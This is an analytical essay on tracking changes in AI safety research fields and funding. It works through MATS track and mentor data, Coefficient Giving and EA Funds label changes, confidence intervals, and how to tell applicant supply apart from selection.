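MATS used five tracks for its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, and listed seven for the autumn. It described only "Biosecurity" and "Founding and Field-Building" as new, which seems to leave five continuing from the summer. Empirical and Theory kept their names, and a reader might assume that the other three on each list also correspond.

Going by their descriptions, the old and new tracks do not match that neatly. The topics in the old Policy & Strategy track are now split between "Policy and Governance" and "Strategy and Forecasting". Technical Governance no longer has its own track. In its winter 2027 list, MATS puts "the technical systems that make governance enforceable" under Policy and Governance, but puts physical-layer verification, which sounds closely related, under Systems Security. The stream led by Mauricio Baker and Anjay Friedman appears in both of these tracks.

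Even the old names were inconsistent. In Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program*, a stored copy of the program's own page, the filter for one track is labeled Compute Infrastructure, but the text below it uses "compute governance" for the same area. The first name suggests Systems Security and the second suggests policy.

| Summer 2026 track | Later track or tracks | Group that allows comparison |
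|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Empirical; some of Biosecurity | Experiments |
| Theory | Theory | Theory |
| Policy & Strategy | Policy and Governance; Strategy and Forecasting; perhaps some of Biosecurity | Governance, strategy and security |
| Technical Governance | Mostly Policy and Governance; some Systems Security | Governance, strategy and security |
| Compute Infrastructure | Mostly Systems Security; perhaps some Policy and Governance | Governance, strategy and security |
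| None | Founding and Field-Building | Report separately |

The mapping is a judgement based on the published descriptions and does not come from MATS. It reduces five old tracks and seven new ones to only three comparable groups, because it has to merge tracks that don't match one to one. A chart that uses the track names would show biosecurity rising from nothing in autumn 2026, but at least one summer stream already worked on biological risk. To group this work correctly, a coder would have to read the biosecurity projects and assign each one by its method.

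Merging the old tracks raises another problem because applicants could choose more than one. In summer 2026, 445 people chose Policy & Strategy, 373 chose Technical Governance and 277 chose Compute Infrastructure. These add up to 1,095 choices, but they could represent as few as 445 people if everyone who chose either of the smaller tracks also chose the largest. The merged group therefore attracted between 20 and 50 percent of the 2,203 applicants. Only MATS has the records needed to calculate the exact figure.

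An analyst can build a better crosswalk by coding one cohort under both schemes. If 30 of 40 projects in the old Policy & Strategy track belong under Policy and Governance, the analyst could assign three-quarters of that track to it in earlier years too. This assumes the split was always the same, so the double-coded cohort should be as close as possible to the change of scheme.

The categories used in a past year have to come from a copy of the page saved at the time. On its page for summer 2025, MATS says that fellows worked across "the established five-track structure", but further down it lists today's seven tracks, apparently in text shared by all its program pages. Anyone who took the 2025 categories from that list would include a Biosecurity track that did not yet exist.

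#### Coefficient Giving's funds

Open Philanthropy changed its categories when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In November, it announced in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that its programs would become funds, which outside donors can join. A separate set of featured grants for each fund has replaced the central database.

Old grants now carry the new labels. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Research on Trends in Machine Learning* lists a $42,000 grant under Navigating Transformative AI, the name of a new fund. The grant's description still gives its focus area as "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", the only label on Open Philanthropy's original page. An analyst who joined an old download to a new one without a crosswalk between the labels would see one category disappear and another appear.

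That pair of labels is easy to match. The capacity-building program is harder to match because Coefficient Giving split its work between Navigating Transformative AI and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The team, its structure and what it worked on stayed the same, so a rise in the AI fund's total after the split could consist entirely of grants that the same people would have made anyway under another heading.

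| Old label | New fund | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Potential risks from advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI | Match directly |
| Growing the global catastrophic risk community, later Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | Navigating Transformative AI, or Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities | Read each grant and decide whether it is mainly about AI |

The old labels were not consistent either, as grants for MATS show:

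| Grant | Amount | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth cohort, through AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Growing the global catastrophic risk community |
| Fourth cohort, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $428,942 | Potential risks from advanced AI |
| MATS program, May 2024 | $2,381,609 | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| Program extension, October 2024 | $709,567 | Potential risks from advanced AI |

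The first and third rows come from Open Philanthropy's own pages. The second comes from Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* and the fourth from Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*. The funder paid for the fourth cohort under two headings. A filter for the AI label would find $1.1 million of the $4.8 million in the table, or 24 percent. Coding each grant by its content avoids most of this problem.

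#### A fund that closes

Sometimes a successor fund has a different scope. EA Funds is closing the Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund with a new team. It describes the overlap in scope as substantial but not exact. The new fund will support biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they involve AI. It may also fund some work on digital sentience and on how a future with advanced AI could go well, though it expects to make few such grants.

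If an analyst joined the two funds into one line, ordinary biosecurity grants would disappear at the join because the later fund's scope excludes them. The analyst could fix this by removing those grants from the earlier years too. There is no similar fix for the change of grantmakers, so a chart should show two lines or mark the break.

The new fund plans quarterly reports with totals by cause area. The totals will include grants it keeps out of the public database for privacy, so they may not match a count of the individual records.

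### When to give a confidence interval

A confidence interval shows how far an estimate could be off because of chance. Whether a count needs one depends on the question. Six of the twelve PIBBSS fellows in 2024 worked on language models, going by their project descriptions. As a statement about that cohort, 50 percent needs no interval because the count includes every fellow. A coder may have misread a project, but that isn't sampling error.

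Intervals are necessary when the records are a random sample from a larger set, such as the 100 awards a year that the Federation of American Scientists drew from about 1,000. They are also necessary when an analyst has corrected the shares for a model's mistakes, since the error rates are estimated from a checked sample.

Even when the data cover a full cohort, an interval is needed if the question is about the process that produced it. At least five of 18 PIBBSS fellows worked on language models in 2023, so the share rose by 22 points the next year. With groups this small, the 95 percent interval for the change runs from roughly −13 to +57 points, so the same admissions process could have produced both cohorts by chance. The observed rise is therefore weak evidence that PIBBSS had become more inclined to admit people who work on language models.

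MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* uses intervals in this second way. In the tenth cohort, 76 of 918 men passed selection, or 8.3 percent, with an interval of 6.7 to 10.2. One of 25 non-binary applicants passed, or 4 percent, with an interval of 0.7 to 19.5. This interval is so wide that the group's underlying rate could be half that of men or double it. The men, women and non-binary people in the table total only 1,373 of the 2,203 applicants, and the intervals don't account for the rest.

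MATS (2026) calculates many of its intervals by bootstrapping. It randomly draws a new cohort of the same size from the real one, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and recalculates the result. It does this 2,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

Bootstrapping works badly for dollar shares when one grant dominates. About 37 percent of the redrawn sets leave out any given grant, and others include it two or three times. If that grant is worth $55 million, the interval mostly reflects how often the computer happened to pick it. Reporting the share with and without the grant is clearer.

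Checking many categories will also turn up some changes by chance. Comparing eight research areas across five year-to-year changes takes 40 tests, and at the 95 percent level about two would give false alarms even if nothing had changed. MATS does not correct for this across its 31 analyses. It relies mainly on whether a result appears again in other cohorts, and warns against reading much into a single one. For a disciplinary trend, that means waiting for a third or fourth year with the same categories, and leaving out the latest year while late grants are still arriving.

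## Telling a change in selection from a change in supply

Suppose a fellowship receives 1,000 applications, 300 of them from people trained outside computing, and admits 5 percent of each group. Of its 50 fellows, 15, or 30 percent, trained outside computing. The next year, the same number of people apply from outside computing, but 1,000 more apply from within it, and the program again admits 5 percent of each group. Now 15 of its 100 fellows trained outside computing, so their share has halved even though the program admitted both groups at the same rate as before.

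A program that had turned against outsiders could end up with the same cohort. If 600 of the 2,000 applicants had trained outside computing, admitting 2.5 percent of them and 6.1 percent of the computer scientists would also give 15 outsiders among 100 fellows. The list of fellows looks the same either way, so an analyst needs other records:

| Possible cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
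| The funder or program changed its preferences | Acceptance rates by field change, even among equally strong applicants |
| Different people applied | The mix of applicants changes, while acceptance rates by field hold steady |
| Mentors in some areas were unavailable | The program takes nearly every suitable mentor in those areas and still has few |
| Applicants described the same work in new words | The change disappears when coders classify old and new proposals by the same rules |

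MATS gives a similar warning about its own cohorts, whose outcomes depend partly on who applied and not only on how the program selected.

### Applicants and offers at MATS

The most detailed figures available are for MATS's tenth cohort, in summer 2026. They count research tracks, not fields of training, and they come from the unsigned web pages discussed earlier, so they are provisional. Applicants could choose several tracks. According to MATS, 2,203 people made 3,465 choices, and the 126 who received offers had made 186 of them:

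| Track | Choices by all applicants | Share | Choices by people with offers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 49% | 107 | 58% |
| Theory | 687 | 20% | 36 | 19% |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 13% | 17 | 9% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 11% | 20 | 11% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 8% | 6 | 3% |

The table records what people were interested in when they applied, not the projects they were offered, so it does not establish that MATS favoured experimenters and was neutral about theorists. Someone who chose both Empirical and Theory and was offered a place on an interpretability experiment is counted in both rows. At least 17 of the 36 people in the Theory row had also chosen Empirical, because 107 and 36 add up to 143 and only 126 people received offers.

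The other 19 may not all have theory projects either. Applicants chose specific streams only at the third stage, and according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, some applied to streams they had not marked at the start.

A comparison between people who chose Empirical and people who didn't avoids the overlap, because everyone belongs to exactly one group. Subtracting the Empirical figures from the totals gives the second group. The percentages show how many people survived each step:

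| Step | Chose Empirical | Did not choose Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,683 | 520 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,592 (95%) | 399 (77%) |
| Reached the mentors' review | 638 (40%) | 166 (42%) |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 147 (23%) | 42 (25%) |
| Received an offer | 107 (73%) | 19 (45%) |

Overall, 6.4 percent of people who had chosen Empirical and 3.7 percent of those who had not received offers. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't look like a general preference for experimenters, because people who had not chosen Empirical did slightly better in the two middle steps, where MATS and its mentors compared candidates most closely.

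Most of the gap comes from the last step. Streams made offers to the people at the top of their lists and put the rest on a waiting list, so how many got in depended on how many places each stream had. If the streams outside the Empirical track had few places, that alone could explain why fewer than half of the 42 people got in. MATS has the number of places per stream, which would show whether it does.

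The first screen is harder to interpret. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It may have removed more of the second group because more of them were unprepared, or because it undervalued unfamiliar backgrounds. The screen rejected only 212 people, so two readers could check its decisions in a few days.

The written summary can't replace the table because the two disagree. According to the summary, Theory and Compute Infrastructure applicants had higher pass rates than Empirical applicants at most stages. In the table, Theory applicants had a higher pass rate than Empirical applicants at only one of four steps, and Compute Infrastructure applicants at none.

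#### The scoring rule

MATS's formula for scoring applicants to the Empirical track is more direct evidence of what the program wanted. Research skills make up 50 percent of the score, technical execution 35 percent, and soft skills 15 percent. Machine-learning engineering is half of technical execution, or 17.5 percent of the total. MATS then multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they applied to, 0.85 if it is adjacent, and 0.6 if it is distant.

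If two applicants score 8 out of 10 on everything, but one has direct experience and the other distant experience, their final scores are 8.0 and 6.4. A rule like this could easily put a good biologist behind an equally good machine-learning researcher. But it is based on experience, not degrees, so a physicist who had spent years running experiments on models would lose no points.

One cohort's selection rule can't show that preferences changed. MATS's tenth cohort was the first with a central review; before that, streams reviewed their own applicants. The applicant pool was also about 70 percent larger than the previous cohort's, so a different mix of fellows could have come from the new procedure, the larger pool or both. Scoring résumés from earlier cohorts by the new rule would separate these causes, and MATS acknowledges that a proper comparison would require doing so.

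The mix can also shift when places move between research areas, even if every mentor keeps the same selection criteria. In the MATS data, interpretability mentors put heavy weight on mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight mentors valued software engineering and soft skills. When MATS planned in 2024 to move places from interpretability to oversight and control, it may have been choosing more programmers and fewer mathematicians, intentionally or not.

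### The supply of mentors

In 2024 a critic who works in AI policy suggested that MATS was moving too slowly into governance. The critic argued that fellows' interests resulted partly from MATS's own selection process and mentor pool, and pointed to ERA, a Cambridge fellowship that had chosen to prioritize governance. MATS replied that it couldn't find enough mentors. It had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It tried again that winter with little success. For the next two programs it contacted 25 people, seven of whom were interested, and it had four governance mentors for summer 2024, progress that the critic welcomed.

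MATS thought other fellowships were already using much of the available talent. It also suspected that some policy researchers were wary of a program so closely associated with alignment and Berkeley. Money was not the obstacle that summer, and MATS said it would expand its governance work if more strong mentors came forward.

ERA's plan is good evidence that governance mentors existed, but they might have refused to work with MATS. If they would have refused because of MATS's reputation, then MATS faced a real shortage that it had helped to cause.

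The next winter provides a better test, because MATS published the tracks of the people who applied to be mentors as well as those it accepted:

| Track, winter 2024–25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 (31%) |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 (22%) |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 (23%) |
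| AI agency (theories of agents and how they interact) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 (13%) |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 (10%) |
| **Total** | **86** | **38** | **44%** | **77** |

The program's choices clearly affected the number of interpretability mentors more than supply did. Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and the lowest acceptance rate, as expected given that the program had said it wanted less interpretability. At the average acceptance rate, the field would have had about eleven mentors instead of seven.

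Governance no longer simply lacked volunteers, since nine of the 15 applicants did not become mentors. MATS's earlier account could still be right, because those nine may not have been good enough. Twelve advisers rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. Five of the advisers worked on governance, national security or information security, so the panel included people who could judge policy work. Publishing the average ratings by track would show whether governance applicants faced a higher bar.

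Governance mentors also had fewer fellows each, 1.3 compared with an average of 2.0. At that average, governance would have had 12 fellows, or 16 percent of the cohort. Some mentors in the program took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, but the published figures don't break this down by track, so governance mentors could have wanted small teams or MATS could have given them few places.

A general shortage of mentors has become a weaker explanation since then, because MATS has accepted a smaller share of would-be mentors. It accepted all of them in summer 2022. For summer 2025, the comments on its post about mentor selection put the number of would-be mentors at 115, and a reader's count of the mentors listed on the program's website implied that MATS had accepted about 47 percent. MATS reported accepting 27 percent for winter 2026.

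MATS has also said that its mentors and their research have become less theoretical and more empirical, and that more mentors now care mainly about skill in carrying out research, generally in machine learning. A critic attributed this to the job market, where the organisations hiring machine-learning researchers have the most money and attract the most applicants. If so, supply and selection moved in the same direction, and the whole change should not be credited to either.

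### Fields that are hard to recruit from

PIBBSS's reviews show that it found philosophers and physicists easier to attract than legal and political theorists, and that it struggled to attract social scientists for at least two years. It blamed its own outreach. Since PIBBSS wanted legal and political theorists, their shortage among its fellows is poor evidence that it, or AI safety generally, was rejecting them.

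After 2022, PIBBSS also planned to change whom it admitted. It would favour people with some machine-learning experience for certain projects, be less likely to accept people without graduate-level research experience, and be more careful about people with competing academic or professional obligations. Comparing the 2022 cohort with later ones therefore mixes the effects of outreach with those of the new admission criteria.

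Academic career incentives can change the mix by research area or method even when the same people take part. PIBBSS suspected that these incentives had led fellows to aim for something like a journal paper when a forum post would have been quicker. It also thought the incentives could influence the choice of topic. An economist who needs to publish in economics may choose a different problem from one who has left academia, though both count as economists.

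### Whether money follows research

Funders may create new research areas or pay for what researchers already want to do. If grants for an area usually come before its papers, funders' preferences are the more likely cause of a shift in the disciplinary mix. If papers come first, funders may be responding to the supply of researchers.

A 2026 genealogy of AI safety research directions appears to show whether selection or supply changed. It combines 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026 with preprint counts from keyword searches, and takes its money figures from 79 itemised grants worth $763.6 million. It concludes that money and attention rarely arrive together. Interpretability has about 37 times as many preprints as its grants would predict, while governance has more money than its preprints would predict.

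The factor of 37 depends on an interpretability total of $1.04 million, which is much too low. The compiler counts singular learning theory as interpretability. Open Philanthropy's grant to Timaeus, which works on that theory, was $1,557,000, more than the total. Adding it would reduce the factor from 37 to about 15. Manifund's Trace has over 4,900 grants, so a list of 79 probably misses many others.

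The calculation also assumes that every area should produce the same number of preprints per dollar. Policy researchers often write reports and briefings that never appear on a preprint server, which would make governance look overfunded. About two-thirds of the $96.7 million for evaluations comes from the budgets of government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union, which pay for much besides papers. Some of these budgets are also spread over several years.

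Yearly figures are needed to tell whether the papers or the money came first, because a ratio of total papers to total money couldn't show the order even with perfect data. The genealogy has some useful examples of timing but no consistent pattern. Evaluation groups were already working in 2022 and 2023, while the recorded grants for evaluations begin in 2024. AI control seems to show the opposite, with grants from 2021 and a rise in papers later.

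However, those early control grants went to Redwood Research, whose formal agenda on control dates to 2023, according to the genealogy. Classifying a 2021 grant by what the recipient did later can make funding seem to have led the research when the funder had no such plan. In the governance series, the compiler describes a 46-fold rise, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, but gives no figure for 2019, the year of the $55 million grant to Georgetown.

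The number of interpretability preprints grew about 9.5-fold between 2021 and 2025, from 69 to 657. Over the same period, the number of all AI safety preprints grew nearly 11-fold, from 351 to 3,813. The two counts come from searches with different keywords, so the comparison is rough, but interpretability seems to have grown along with the field rather than by displacing other safety work.

None of this shows whether changes in funding cause changes in research or result from them, and both could be responding to something else. For example, ChatGPT made AI a political issue in late 2022 and gave funders and researchers the same reason to change direction.

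### Old work under new names

The genealogy also shows how renaming can look like decline. Its last recorded event for "reward modelling" (training a model to predict which outputs people prefer) is from 2017. But the technique became a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and preprints found under that name and related terms rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. An analyst who searched only for the older phrase would wrongly report that researchers had abandoned the area.

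Grant applicants have a stronger reason to change their wording, because they want funding. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite research areas in its 2025 call for proposals, and an applicant could describe a half-finished project in those terms without changing any of the experiments. Someone classifying grants by title would then record a change in research when only the wording had changed. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in AI safety.

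Blind recoding would measure how much of an apparent change in disciplinary mix comes from changes in labeling. An analyst mixes old and new proposals, removes names and dates, and asks coders to classify them all by one set of rules. The analyst should also replace fashionable terms with plain descriptions of the work, because a phrase such as "AI control" would give away a proposal's age and might sway the coder.

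Suppose the original labels put 10 of 40 proposals under evaluations in 2022 and 20 of 40 in 2025, a rise from 25 to 50 percent. If blind coders find 16 in 2022 and 20 in 2025, the real rise is from 40 to 50 percent. The other 15 points came from new labels for work that people were already doing.

### Records that would decide between the explanations

The most useful missing records are rejected applications, coded by the same rules as the successful ones. Coders should not know which applications succeeded, or they may see more machine learning in those. An analyst could then apply the first year's acceptance rates to the second year's applicants. In the example that opened this section, this method predicts 15 outsiders among 100 fellows for the program that judged everyone as before. That matches the actual number, so the change came entirely from supply. For the program that had turned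 against outsiders, the method predicts 30, but there were only 15, and selection accounts for the difference.

Programs and funders could do this without releasing anyone's application by coding the files themselves and publishing totals. The UK's Alignment Project, which received 800 or more applications, would be a good place to start. For MATS, the totals should include mentors' requested places and ratings by track, since fellows can only join streams that exist.

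Coefficient Giving is the hardest and most important case. It finds most of its grants through its own research, so for much of its money there is no pool of rejected applicants to compare with the grantees. The nearest equivalent would be a list, coded by field, of the projects its staff seriously considered and declined. That list would still omit people the staff never thought to contact, who may include many of the philosophers and social scientists at issue.

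Where applications exist, researchers can code a random sample instead of all of them. If about 30 percent of applicants come from outside computing, a sample of 200 from each of two years gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the change between years. That is enough to detect a large shift in who applies, but detecting a five-point shift would require samples of at least 650 a year.
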